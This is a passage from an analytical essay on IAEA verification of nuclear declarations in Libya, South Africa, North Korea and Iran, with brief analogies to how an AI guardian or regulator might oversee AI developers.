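By this time the IAEA could send its own centrifuge team, because its years in Iraq had given it expertise that it had lacked entirely in 1991. It still had to borrow specialists in weapon design, and it needed them in Libya to examine drawings and instructions for a nuclear explosive, which Khan's network had supplied in late 2001 or early 2002. Western intelligence services had watched Libya's dealings with Khan, but according to Kelley they learned of the drawings only when Libya disclosed them.

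Two inspectors with security clearances from their own governments had one day to read the documents. One was a French weapons engineer, and the other was Kelley, who had been the only weapons engineer in the IAEA's South African investigation. The drawings then went to the United States and Britain for storage, because the IAEA had no procedures for protecting such material and refused to keep it. The two men could not say in public whether the design was accurate. They reported that it showed an arrangement of metal and explosives consistent with a nuclear weapon, and that the agency could not judge whether it would work.

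They then helped the inspection more by using the drawings to list the equipment and facilities that Libya would have needed to make the parts, and looking for these without a briefing from any government. They spent about 30 person-days in the field and visited around 20 places, including universities, missile factories and explosives plants. The IAEA eventually concluded that Libya could not have designed or made weapon components and found no sign that it had tried. Two people who knew how weapons are built had turned a secret document into a list of ordinary industrial equipment that other inspectors could check. This is a good model for borrowing expertise, although it succeeded in a country whose government wanted the case closed.

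The agency did not make full use of the list. The sites listed for continued checks at first included missile factories with furnaces that a weapon programme could have adapted, but the safeguards department soon dropped these factories because they handled no nuclear material. In Libya's case, no one could establish whether the country had handed over the only copy of the drawings. The IAEA noted with concern that much of the network's sensitive information, some of it on weapon design, was in electronic form and so easy to pass on.

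The same focus on nuclear material had left a larger gap elsewhere. Many of Libya's centrifuge parts came from Malaysia, where Scomi Precision Engineering made them from ordinary metals. Malaysia had no known nuclear programme and the factory had no uranium, so safeguards inspectors had no reason to go there. Malaysian customs officers were not trained to recognise centrifuge components, and the parts left the country as general machine parts on false export documents. The IAEA later identified entities in 13 countries, including Malaysia, that were involved in making or shipping the network's equipment.

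## South Africa and North Korea: testing a first declaration

While the Action Team was searching Iraq, other IAEA inspectors were checking the first declarations of two states that had long kept most of their nuclear work to themselves. South Africa sent its initial report in October 1991 and North Korea sent its own in May 1992. Unlike Iraq, neither had lost a war, so the inspectors had only the powers of an ordinary safeguards agreement and whatever else the government chose to offer. North Korea's declaration was false, while South Africa's was true as far as anyone has been able to establish.

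An initial report must be correct, meaning that the listed material exists in the stated amounts and forms, and complete, meaning that the state has left nothing off the list. Inspectors can test correctness by measuring what the state shows them. Completeness is harder to test, because a state that has 100 kg and declares 60 can present all 60 for measurement, and every reading will match the declaration. To detect the other 40 kg, inspectors have to use the plant's records, its waste, and traces left on its equipment to estimate how much the state could have made.

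### Fifteen years of South African enrichment

South Africa enriched uranium at Pelindaba, near Pretoria, in a pilot facility called the Y Plant. *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (Albright, 2015) puts the plant's total output between 1977 and 1990 at about 990 kg of highly enriched uranium, with an average enrichment of 68 per cent. South Africa used 385 kg of this in the cores of seven bombs and finished six of the bombs. It then took them all apart and melted down the uranium before its safeguards agreement came into force in September 1991.

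South Africa's initial report listed the uranium without explaining what it had been for, and the agreement did not require an explanation. In September 1992 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence that anything was missing from the list. According to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, the IAEA's report contained no hint of a weapons programme. Outsiders had guessed from the size of the stock that there had been one, but President F. W. de Klerk did not confirm it until 24 March 1993. A declaration of nuclear material can therefore be complete without mentioning that the state once built bombs with it.

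A team of senior safeguards staff had been testing the declaration since November 1991. The obvious method was to check that the uranium-235 balanced. An enrichment plant neither creates nor destroys this isotope, so the amount in the natural uranium that went in should equal the total in the product and the tails, the depleted uranium left over.

There are so many tails that a small error in their recorded concentration can put the balance out by a large amount. If the tails contained 0.3 per cent uranium-235, making 990 kg of product at 68 per cent would have left about 162 tonnes of tails, holding some 486 kg of uranium-235. If the true concentration differed from the recorded one by a tenth, the balance would be out by 49 kg, nearly two significant quantities. The team's first calculations showed apparent discrepancies at the Y Plant and at a larger plant that made low enriched uranium.

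Rich Hooper, who worked on the enrichment question for the IAEA, described another approach in a conversation that the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory recorded in 2009. The operators had considered the tails worthless and hauled them away, but they had kept detailed operating records for 15 years. Hooper used these to reconstruct what the plant had done in each period, estimate the losses, and calculate how much uranium enriched to 90 per cent it could reasonably have produced. He learned the declared figure only after giving his own, so he could not have adjusted his estimate to fit it.

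The records alone would not have been enough. The plant used an unusual process with peculiar chemical losses, which had reduced its output. An inspector who did not understand these losses would have overestimated the output and suspected a hidden stock. South Africa let the inspectors talk to people who had run the plant and to the scientists who had struggled with its chemistry. Hooper says the inspectors would have had no chance without this help.

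Hooper says that no uranium-235 balance was possible, but the IAEA's report *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) describes one. It says that four further visits and a detailed re-examination of the records had substantially reduced the discrepancy at the Y Plant. Perhaps the team could draw up a balance but Hooper did not think it precise enough to rely on. The agency based its cautious verdict on the balance and the plant's capacity. It found it "reasonable to conclude" that the declared amounts were consistent with what the plant could have made.

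The public report gives no figure for the remaining discrepancy. One significant quantity is less than 4 per cent of the uranium-235 in the plant's total output, so a reconstruction of this kind could miss enough material for a bomb. The declaration was credible because of the mass of detail behind it. The team examined many thousands of records and copied several thousand. To hide some of the product, South Africa would have had to alter figures for feed, losses and shutdowns over many years and keep them all consistent with the plant's chemistry. VERTIC (2021), a British organisation that works on verification, describes the case as the only practical experience of trying to verify how much material an enrichment programme outside safeguards had produced.

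A regulator that tried to reconstruct an AI developer's past training runs would similarly depend on logs the developer had kept for its own purposes and on engineers willing to explain them.

### One weapon engineer and 30 days

After de Klerk's announcement, South Africa invited the IAEA to examine the weapons programme, though no agreement required it to. According to Kelley, the agency was unhappy about having lost control of the Action Team, so it staffed the visits almost entirely with its own employees. Kelley, who was then on its payroll and had an American security clearance, investigated the claim that South Africa had built and destroyed nuclear weapons. That work took about 30 person-days in the field, while checking the uranium accounts took hundreds. The IAEA refers to "nuclear weapons experts" in the plural, but Kelley counts only one cleared engineer.

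The team interviewed the people who had run the programme and visited laboratories, explosive test cells, storage vaults and factories. South Africa granted every request for access, including to places that were not on its own list. Its arms company, Armscor, had kept a logbook of how each completed weapon was assembled. The inspectors compared these logbooks with handwritten lists of the parts that workers had later removed, and checked the identification numbers of the surviving parts. They also audited every transfer of highly enriched uranium between Armscor and the atomic energy corporation that had produced it, and found that all of it had been returned to the corporation.

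Much of this was auditing, which does not require a weapon engineer, but an engineer was useful when the inspectors had to judge what something was for. At the Alkantpan firing range, for example, South Africans had tested armour-piercing rounds made of depleted uranium, a technology that has something in common with one type of nuclear weapon. The team judged that the range's instruments would not have been particularly useful to a bomb programme and found no apparent link to one. It also identified the remaining parts, photographs and drawings that could still help a bomb-maker and recommended that South Africa destroy them.

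Some questions seemed to require weapons knowledge but did not. South Africa had dug two shafts in the Kalahari desert for underground nuclear tests. The two sides agreed that a shaft was useless once reopening it would be harder or more expensive than digging a new one. Hooper, an enrichment specialist, went to watch Armscor's people fill the shafts with sand and concrete.

Inspectors unexpectedly found traces of highly enriched uranium at a firing site where South Africa was supposed to have used only natural uranium. They traced the contamination to a workshop that had handled both. In a country that kept its workshops closed to inspectors, the same finding might have led to an accusation that nobody could settle.

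### What the destroyed records made impossible

De Klerk had ordered the destruction of the programme's documents on 17 March 1993, and officials finished the job on 23 March, the day before his speech. Most of the sensitive weapon parts had already gone. The inspectors could therefore not examine the design documents. The losses and gaps affected some questions much more than others:

| Question | What the inspectors had | What they could conclude |
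|---|---|---|
| Had all the bomb uranium gone back? | Transfer and dismantling records for the highly enriched uranium | Yes |
| What happened to the first device and the experimental models? | No records of their dismantling | No sign that sensitive parts survived |
| Where did the natural and depleted uranium go? | No transfer records, because staff had treated it as ordinary metal | No sign that a substantial amount was missing |
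| Who had supplied the programme from abroad? | Nothing, because South Africa had excluded the question in advance | Nothing |

South Africa also excluded questions about the aircraft and missiles that might have carried the bombs. Kelley thinks both exclusions were reasonable and did not prevent the inspectors from settling the case. But the first mistake he lists to avoid in future is destroying evidence before anyone has analysed it properly.

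Bomb designs are dangerous to keep, however, and the inspectors themselves recommended that South Africa destroy the remaining archive after three months. A state giving up its weapons has to choose between keeping the papers that would prove its account and making sure nobody else can use them. South Africa could destroy the designs without losing much credibility because it had kept its uranium accounting records, which held no weapon secrets.

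According to Kelley, in the late 1990s the IAEA lost its files on the inspectors' daily work in South Africa. Somebody found some of them in 2008, but the agency shredded them, so most of what the inspectors learned about how to do the job is gone.

### Why the formal all-clear came in 2010

The agency had accepted South Africa's account of its highly enriched uranium by September 1993, and Kelley says it officially finished verifying the correctness of the initial report by 1995. But the first year for which it drew its broader conclusion about the country was 2010.

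Part of the delay was legal, because South Africa did not adopt the necessary Additional Protocol until September 2002. Waste also contributed, because thousands of drums at Pelindaba contained small quantities of highly enriched uranium that took years to measure. Albright reports that this work raised the declared stock slightly. The waste measurements can't be the whole explanation, because some continued until 2012, two years after the agency reached its conclusion. No published account gives a single reason for the eight years after 2002.

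Kelley regards the late work as an accounting problem and says nobody feared the weapons programme would return. The IAEA had stopped its special monitoring of the old weapons sites in 2004. Still, the agency did not clear South Africa until 17 years after de Klerk's speech, even though the government had answered nearly every question.

### North Korea's plutonium and its waste

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985 and had 18 months to conclude a safeguards agreement, but took until April 1992. Its initial report listed several installations that the IAEA had not officially known about, according to *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997), part of a history that the agency published. One was an unfinished reprocessing plant at the Yongbyon nuclear centre, a large building that the North Koreans called the Radiochemical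 Laboratory.

North Korea declared less than 100 g of plutonium. It said it had separated all of it in 1990 from damaged fuel rods from its small reactor, in a single campaign (one run of a batch of fuel through its reprocessing plant). When Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, asked whether there had been a pilot plant, officials told him they had gone straight to this plant from a laboratory experiment in the 1970s that yielded a few grams.

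Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste, and wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle plutonium. Albright (1994), in *North Korean Plutonium Production*, reports that the operators were willing to provide the most radioactive waste but had no equipment for sampling it, so they improvised. North Korean officials later said that some of the operators had received excessive doses of radiation. The samples went to the agency's laboratory near Vienna and to associated laboratories in Europe and the United States.

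The first comparison was between the product and the waste. In a reactor, uranium gradually turns into plutonium-239. If the fuel stays in longer, some of that plutonium absorbs more neutrons and becomes plutonium-240 and then plutonium-241, so the mixture depends on how much the fuel has been irradiated. Reprocessing does not noticeably change the mixture, because it is a chemical process and all plutonium isotopes behave alike in it. When a plant processes one batch of fuel, most of the plutonium goes into the product and a trace stays in the waste, and both should contain the isotopes in the same proportions.

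The proportion of plutonium-240 in the waste and the glove boxes differed from that in the plutonium North Korea had presented. At least some of the waste had therefore come from other fuel, whose plutonium was missing from the declaration. The waste that belonged to the declared plutonium was missing too. In a briefing to the Security Council, published by the IAEA (1993), Blix compared the plutonium and the waste to two gloves that did not match, and said there should be two more gloves somewhere. The agency also calculated that the fuel had been irradiated more than North Korea claimed, which again suggested that there was more plutonium.

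### How plutonium can be dated

The second comparison was between dates. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241, another radioactive element, with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so freshly separated plutonium contains almost none, and it then builds up at a known rate. If R is the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining atom of plutonium-241, the time since separation is

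t = ln(1 + R) / λ

where λ is the decay rate, ln 2 divided by 14.3 years, or about 0.0485 a year. The formula ignores the decay of the americium itself, which is negligible over a few years. After one year R is about 5 per cent, after two years 10 per cent, and after three years 16 per cent.

If North Korea had separated plutonium only in the spring of 1990, every sample from the summer of 1992 should have given a ratio of about 11 per cent. Albright reports that the results instead pointed to distinct efforts in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

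An early date alone would be weak evidence, because a poor separation leaves some americium behind and makes the plutonium look older than it is. A late date is harder to explain away, because plutonium does not lose its americium unless someone purifies it again. But the workers could in principle have purified the same plutonium twice, so the dates show how often they purified plutonium, not how much fuel they processed.

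### Grams or kilograms

North Korea responded that waste from the 1975 experiment had mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had not properly allowed for differences in irradiation between fuel rods. According to Albright, some American and IAEA officials thought this could explain a few of the inconsistencies, if one accepted North Korea's description of how it had run the reactor. It could not explain the measurements in the glove boxes. The operators had few records to support their claims.

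The inspectors worked out two explanations of their own. North Korea might have reprocessed more fuel from an old Soviet-supplied research reactor than it had admitted, which would have yielded a few tens of grams at most. Or it might have removed many more rods from the newer reactor and obtained several kilograms, perhaps enough for a bomb. The samples fitted both explanations because isotope ratios are the same in a speck as in a kilogram, so even perfect laboratory analysis could not have shown which was correct.

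To do that, the agency needed to know how much waste there was. Blix told the Security Council that each kilogram of separated plutonium leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. At that rate, the declared plutonium would have left less than 20 cubic metres. Albright thought North Korea might have separated 6 to 13 kg, which would have left 1,200 to 2,600 cubic metres. Storing that much waste takes a building or a row of tanks, whereas a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist.

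In September 1992 two IAEA officials visited a building near the Radiochemical Laboratory. They saw a single storey under military control, with no nuclear equipment. American satellite photographs taken over several years showed that the building had been built with two storeys and that somebody had since piled earth around the lower one. Earlier pictures also showed two trenches running towards it from the laboratory, as if for pipes. At a second site, the photographs showed round and square openings in a concrete structure. Inspectors recognised this layout from a waste store at Tuwaitha in Iraq. Both sites stood beside Soviet-supplied reactors. Later photographs showed the second site covered with earth and planted with trees and shrubs.

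### Who was ahead of whom

The two investigations needed different kinds of help. In South Africa the inspectors knew less than the people they were inspecting about both the enrichment process and the weapons, and they relied on the hosts' explanations and one engineer to fill the gaps. A hostile government could have defeated them by keeping quiet.

In North Korea, the inspectors could learn more than the state realized. Dimitri Perricos, who worked on both Iraq and North Korea for the IAEA, says in the PNNL conversations that the agency's technical ability had suddenly increased because of Iraq. The North Koreans were under no obligation to allow swipe sampling but agreed to it because "they didn't know what we could learn". The agency had not had time to report what the technique could do. The detection required radiochemistry better than North Korea expected and satellites that only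 a few states possessed, but it did not require knowledge of how to build a bomb.

This makes North Korea a poor example of a less capable guardian catching a more capable party. The inspectors were perhaps worse at making plutonium weapons, but they were much better at measuring traces of plutonium, which was the skill that mattered. A better-informed government could have cleaned the glove boxes or refused the swipes. North Korea did learn, and in 2008, during talks on a later declaration, it denied ever having agreed to sampling at its nuclear sites, according to the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons*. An AI guardian that relies on a test the developer does not understand will probably lose its advantage in a similar way once the developer has seen the results.

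### The refused special inspection

North Korea had invited IAEA officials to visit any site, even one not in its initial report. Blix first tried to use this invitation to return to the two suspected waste stores, because an informal visit would be less dramatic. North Korea replied that the sites were military and unrelated to its nuclear work, and objected that the agency had used information from a third party. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) records the inspectors' answer that their own samples had already cast doubt on the declaration, so they could not ignore what they had learned about the sites.

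On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection, the first the agency had ever sought at a site that a state had not declared. The agency's Board of Governors saw the satellite photographs in a closed session, and on 25 February it called on North Korea to comply and asked for a report within a month.

Hooper thinks the photographs mattered more in the long run than the request. Until then, he says in the PNNL conversations, the Board had held that the agency should not use information that only some states could supply. That rule had kept inspectors uninformed about Iraq. After the photographs, it was understood that they could accept intelligence from member states as a routine part of safeguards.

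North Korea refused to give way, and on 12 March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the Board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement and referred the matter to the Security Council. The Council passed a resolution on 11 May calling on North Korea to comply, with thirteen members in favour and China and Pakistan abstaining, but the resolution imposed no penalty. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect, but still kept the inspectors away from the two sites. That August it said it would accept a team only to change the tapes and batteries in the surveillance equipment, according to the UN Security Council's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1993).

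In 1994 the IAEA lost its other way of checking North Korea's declaration. North Korea claimed that almost all the fuel in its small reactor had been there since 1986. If so, it could not have removed enough to make several kilograms of plutonium. The inspectors wanted to test this claim by measuring a few hundred rods from known positions in the core, because irradiation varies with position. In May the operators began unloading the fuel before the inspectors had agreed to the arrangements. They worked round the clock with a new machine that Western intelligence had not known about, and had removed nearly half the fuel by 27 May. North Korea offered samples from the storage pond instead. The IAEA refused, because it could learn little from rods without knowing where in the core they had been.

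### Detection and enforcement

Inspections began in May 1992, and the inconsistencies started to appear in July. The inspectors detected the problem quickly but never established how much plutonium was involved. Enforcement was up to governments, which had other concerns to weigh. The United States proposed sanctions in June 1994, North Korea repeated that sanctions would mean war, and former President Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang. In October the two countries signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea would freeze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and two modern reactors.

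Under the agreement, North Korea would not have to satisfy the IAEA about its initial report until much of the reactor project was complete, which Fischer expected to take at least five to seven years. He concludes that the United States decided it could accept not knowing how much plutonium North Korea had already separated, but could not accept further production. That choice was defensible, since Albright estimated that the reactor fuel unloaded in 1994 held about 25 kg of plutonium, far more than anyone suspected North Korea of hiding. The choice also suggests that a more exact measurement of the old plutonium might not have changed what governments did.

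IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to monitor the freeze. According to a later IAEA summary, 17 rounds of technical talks brought no progress on the main issues. In September 2000 the agency estimated that it would need three to four years to verify the 1992 declaration, but North Korea would not discuss a plan for the work. In December 2002, after the Agreed Framework broke down over reports of a secret enrichment programme, North Korea cut the seals, disabled the cameras and ordered the inspectors out. Monitors returned in 2007, after North Korea's first nuclear test, and had to leave again in 2009. More recent satellite images, described by the American research institute CSIS, show a finished building at Yongbyon that many observers believe is a new enrichment plant.

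Kelley counts only two special inspections in about 50 years, Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993, and argues that the agency has in practice forfeited the right to conduct them. It prefers what it calls transparency visits, which a state can present as voluntary. These worked well in South Africa, where the government wanted inspectors to see everything. North Korea offered visits to any site, but the offer ended when the inspectors named the two places they most needed to see.

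## Iran: traces, weapons work without nuclear material, and lost access

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant near Natanz. The following February Iran acknowledged two unfinished plants there, a pilot plant and a much larger commercial one. It also acknowledged that a workshop of the Kalaye Electric Company in Tehran had made centrifuge parts. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), Iran insisted that nobody had tested these parts with nuclear material, there or anywhere else. It described the programme as home-grown and based on open sources. If both claims were true, the centrifuge sites should have been free of enriched uranium, and inspectors could check this by testing dust wiped from surfaces.

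### What a particle can show

Environmental sampling works at an enrichment plant because the process leaks. Uranium passes through the centrifuges as uranium hexafluoride gas. When a little escapes from a valve or a pipe joint, it reacts with moisture in the air and forms solid particles, which settle on floors, equipment and clothing. Each particle has the same proportion of uranium-235 as the gas it came from. Even a particle a thousandth of a millimetre across contains several billion uranium atoms, enough for a mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by mass and counts them, to measure that proportion.

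Inspectors wipe surfaces with squares of clean cotton, seal the cloths in plastic bags and send them for analysis under code numbers, so the analysts do not know which country the cloths come from. Analysts can dissolve the whole cloth and measure the average composition of its uranium, or pick out particles and measure them one at a time.

Measuring particles one at a time is slower, but it lets analysts find things they would miss in an average. Suppose a cloth carries 999 particles of natural uranium and one particle of the same size enriched to 60 per cent. The average comes to about 0.77 per cent uranium-235, barely above the natural 0.71 per cent. An analyst who measures the particles singly will see that one of them came from an enrichment plant.

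A particle of enriched uranium does not show how much there was, or who enriched it and where. Dust also travels on equipment and sometimes on inspectors, as the IAEA had learned from its contaminated samples in Iraq.

### Whose uranium was it?

Samples that inspectors took at Natanz in March and June 2003 contained particles of highly enriched uranium, the Arms Control Association reported that year. Sampling at Kalaye took longer to arrange. A workshop that only makes centrifuge parts is not a nuclear facility that a state must declare, so the IAEA had to appeal to Iran's promise of transparency when it asked to take samples there. It asked again in July and got the samples in August. They contained particles of highly enriched and low enriched uranium, and neither matched the material in Iran's declared inventory.

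Iran replied that the particles had arrived on imported centrifuge parts. This was plausible, but Iran had earlier told the IAEA that its programme was home-grown and that it had not enriched uranium. The particles had to come from either enrichment in Iran or imported parts, so the inspectors could show that the declaration was wrong before they knew where the uranium came from.

In October, faced with the sampling results and an approaching deadline from the agency's board, Iran also admitted that it had tested centrifuges at Kalaye in 1999 and 2002, using 1.9 kg of imported uranium hexafluoride. It had earlier blamed leaking valves for the missing gas. That much natural uranium hexafluoride contains about 9 g of uranium-235, roughly one eight-thousandth of a significant quantity, so a material balance alone would have given inspectors little reason to pursue it. Similarly, Iran acknowledged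 some uranium chemistry experiments only after the agency had analysed waste and found a compound that the experiments had produced. Iran had recorded the uranium used in them as a processing loss.

The IAEA still had to test the claim about imported parts. It obtained a list of the imported and Iranian-made components and sampled all the major ones. In January 2005 its inspectors visited places outside Iran where the supply network had stored parts before shipping them. That May, Pakistan flew centrifuge components to Vienna for comparison, according to Arms Control Wonk's *IAEA Receives Pakistani Centrifuge Components, Uranium Samples* (2005). The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005) reports that the results tended "on balance" to support Iran's account of where most of the highly enriched uranium had come from.

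The laboratory work on the Pakistani parts took a little over two months, but getting the parts had taken nearly two years and required the cooperation of a nuclear-armed state outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA had to borrow a reference sample, much as it had borrowed experts in Iraq. If it had announced in 2003 that Iran had made the highly enriched uranium, it would have been wrong about most of it. In early 2006 the IAEA was still looking for the source of the low enriched particles and some of the highly enriched ones (IAEA 2006).

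The agency's laboratory also caught an error in Iran's dates. Iran had said it separated small amounts of plutonium in experiments that ended in 1993, but samples from September 2004 suggested that the plutonium was younger. Iran then explained its staff had purified one bottle of solution in 1995 and another in 1998. The same ambiguity had arisen in North Korea.

### Weapons work without nuclear material

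Enrichment leaves uranium that inspectors can measure and dust that they can sample. But computer modeling of a bomb, work on its electronics and tests of conventional explosives may leave only documents, purchase records and the memories of the people who did the work.

The IAEA has few ways of collecting such evidence on its own. Its November 2011 report on possible weapons work in Iran drew on more than a thousand pages of documents that one government supplied. It also used information from more than ten states, including records of purchases and scientists' travel. The agency added its own interviews and research, but without the states' material it would have had only fragments of a case.

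Physical traces sometimes survive, though they may prove little. Iran bulldozed a suspect site in Tehran, Lavisan-Shian, before inspectors could visit. Arms Control Wonk (2012), a specialist blog, recounts that vacuum equipment once stored there carried particles enriched to 36 and 54 per cent. Iran again blamed the supplier. The IAEA could not dismiss this explanation after the comparison with the Pakistani parts, so the particles revealed little about what had happened at the site.

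In December 2015 the agency assessed that Iran's weapons work had not advanced beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of certain technical skills. Israel obtained much better evidence on the night of 31 January 2018, when its agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran, cut open safes and removed 55,000 pages and 183 compact discs holding another 55,000 files. American and British intelligence officials judged the material genuine.

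FDD, a Washington policy institute that opposed the 2015 nuclear deal, describes the archive's contents in *Politics vs. Protocol* (2019). By 2003 Iran had designed a weapon and planned to make five warheads. It had a tunnel complex at the Parchin military site, probably for making uranium components, and a plan for an underground test site. Folders recorded what officials had told the IAEA so that they could repeat the same false account at each meeting. FDD quotes scholars at Harvard's Belfer Center, who concluded that the 2015 assessment had been incorrect and that the programme had been more advanced than anyone outside had known.

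In 2015 the agency had not seen these papers, so more knowledge of bomb design would not have helped it much. The archive also shows how hard Iran had tried to make the work look innocent. In 2003, fearing that the United States would turn to Iran after Iraq, officials split the programme into open and secret parts. Universities and institutes took on research that Iran could plausibly describe as civilian. A physicist advised hiding the work on neutrons because there was no way to explain it. A trained inspector who came across the neutron research could have recognised it as weapons work, but recognising the open research would not have been enough, because Iran had a civilian explanation ready. Even this record is incomplete, since Israeli officials estimate that they took only 20 to 50 per cent of the archive.

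### Intelligence and independence

The more the IAEA relies on what governments tell it, the more it may seem to be working for them. *Intel Inside* (Hibbs, 2012) reports that Russian diplomats began describing the agency's methods as "intelligence-driven". They feared that bad information would give cover for American interference in countries friendly to Russia. Iran's ambassador said that Western states wanted to use safeguards to get into the national security affairs of developing countries.

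Some of these objections are reasonable regardless of who made them. Governments choose what evidence to give the IAEA and when. Hibbs points out that they also degrade photographs and other evidence before sharing it, to protect their methods, which makes it harder to authenticate. In late 2012, officials of a country hostile to Iran's programme leaked to the Associated Press a document with calculations of a bomb's yield, hoping to strengthen their case. Hibbs thinks the IAEA had probably already seen the document and debated internally whether it was genuine.

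In its defence, the agency says it uses outside information as a lead and tests it against other evidence. It has rejected intelligence before, notably on Iraq in 2003. It can also confirm a tip with its own instruments. In September 2018 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the United Nations that Iran had kept nuclear equipment and material in a warehouse in the Turquzabad district of Tehran and was clearing it out. IAEA inspectors went there several times in 2019 and found traces of radioactive material, which gave the agency its own evidence in addition to Israel's claim.

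This defence is strongest where nuclear material has been present. A warhead calculation may leave no traces to sample, in which case the agency can only compare one document with others. If those come from the same government or its allies, their agreement is weaker evidence. The archive suggests that the central allegation of 2011 was right, but the archive came from a government with a strong interest in the outcome, so it is not fully independent confirmation.

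FDD, by contrast, argues that the IAEA made too little use of the archive because its leaders did not want to endanger the 2015 deal. That charge is hard to assess from outside because the agency keeps much of its inspection work confidential. The IAEA did conclude in May 2025 that Iran had run an undeclared, structured nuclear programme until the early 2000s and had used undeclared material in some of it, but by then the work was more than twenty years old.

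### What the 2015 deal let inspectors follow

Under its July 2015 deal with six powers, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, keep only a small stock of it, and run about 5,000 centrifuges at Natanz. In return, the other parties lifted sanctions. Inspectors could visit Natanz daily and use electronic seals and instruments on the pipes that measured the enrichment level continuously. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol provisionally.

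The deal went beyond ordinary safeguards by covering things that contain no nuclear material. Cameras monitored the workshops that made rotor tubes and bellows, the hardest centrifuge parts to make, so inspectors could keep a running count of the centrifuges Iran could build. This closed the gap in monitoring that had let Libya's Malaysian supplier go unnoticed, but only for Iran. Inspectors also tracked uranium concentrate from the mills onwards, which made it harder to supply a secret plant.

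The United States left the deal in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed the deal's limits the next year. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and allowing the extra monitoring, and in April it started enriching uranium to 60 per cent. The cameras ran for a while longer, but Iran kept the recordings, and in June 2022 it had the cameras removed.

The IAEA lost continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record that lets inspectors keep relying on an old measurement. A gap in the record of production is very hard to repair. Suppose a workshop can make ten rotors a day and its cameras are off for 300 days. When inspectors return, they can count every centrifuge that Iran shows them, but that count doesn't reduce the number that might exist elsewhere, which could be up to 3,000. To narrow that number down, they would have to reconstruct the period from purchasing and production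 records, as they did for enrichment in South Africa, and Iran would have to be as willing to help as South Africa was.

The agency could still visit Iran's declared enrichment plants and measure the uranium there. From 2021 it was losing track of the machines, but until June 2025 it knew how much enriched uranium Iran had.

### Shut out since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards obligations. The same day Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. The agency planned to inspect it on 13 June, but that morning Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign, which the United States later joined. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Under a new law, Iran suspended cooperation with the agency at the end of the month. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to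 UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran cited safety concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks.

The IAEA's last figure for Iran's most enriched uranium, from just before the bombing, is 440.9 kg enriched up to 60 per cent, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). At 60 per cent, that contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, has said that the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them, but that this does not mean Iran has one. The agency should check the stock monthly but has not done so for about 17 months.

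Access improved for a time, and by November 2025 inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, starting a war that has continued in some form since. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending it, and Grossi said inspections would go ahead, but Iran has still not admitted inspectors to any of the sites bombed in 2025. On 9 September the board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the council is unlikely to act because Russia and China, which can veto any action, opposed the referral.

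In its report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA said it was "increasingly concerned" about the enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared 17 months earlier, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency does not know exactly where the plant is, what state it is in or whether it holds nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Grossi said in March that a significant amount of Iran's most highly enriched uranium was probably stored. The agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material from peaceful use.

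In 2003 the same inspectorate could identify the enrichment of a single speck of dust. Its laboratories have improved since then, but nobody can bring them a sample from Isfahan. Satellites can watch the tunnel entrances, but they could miss the removal of the stock, which as solid uranium hexafluoride would take up less than a fifth of a cubic metre. Matching the inspected party's ability to measure is of little use to inspectors who cannot enter the site, and an AI guardian that depends on entering a developer's premises could face the same problem.

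At the board meeting of 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". They said the agency had lacked continuity of knowledge of the stockpile for a year and a half, and that according to Grossi no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning. Grossi reported that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station.

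Iran blames the loss of access on the attacks and the continuing threat of more. In September its ambassador called safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible". The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* quotes a statement in which Iran also objected to an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. Iran argued that the United States, as a board member, would learn what inspectors found and might use it to choose targets. Iran says it will resume full safeguards when conditions allow, and its president has said that verification must be part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

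The fear about targeting is plausible, since inspectors would learn where the uranium is and which halls survived, and some UN missile inspectors in Iraq did plant sensing devices outside their mandate. It is less clear why this fear should keep inspectors out of undamaged facilities they had visited as recently as the previous autumn. A government that wanted to keep the option of building a bomb would also have reason to make these arguments, and inspectors cannot tell from Vienna which motive is behind them. In its November report, the IAEA acknowledged that the attacks had created an unprecedented situation. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* describes the agency's proposal for a gradual return of inspectors.

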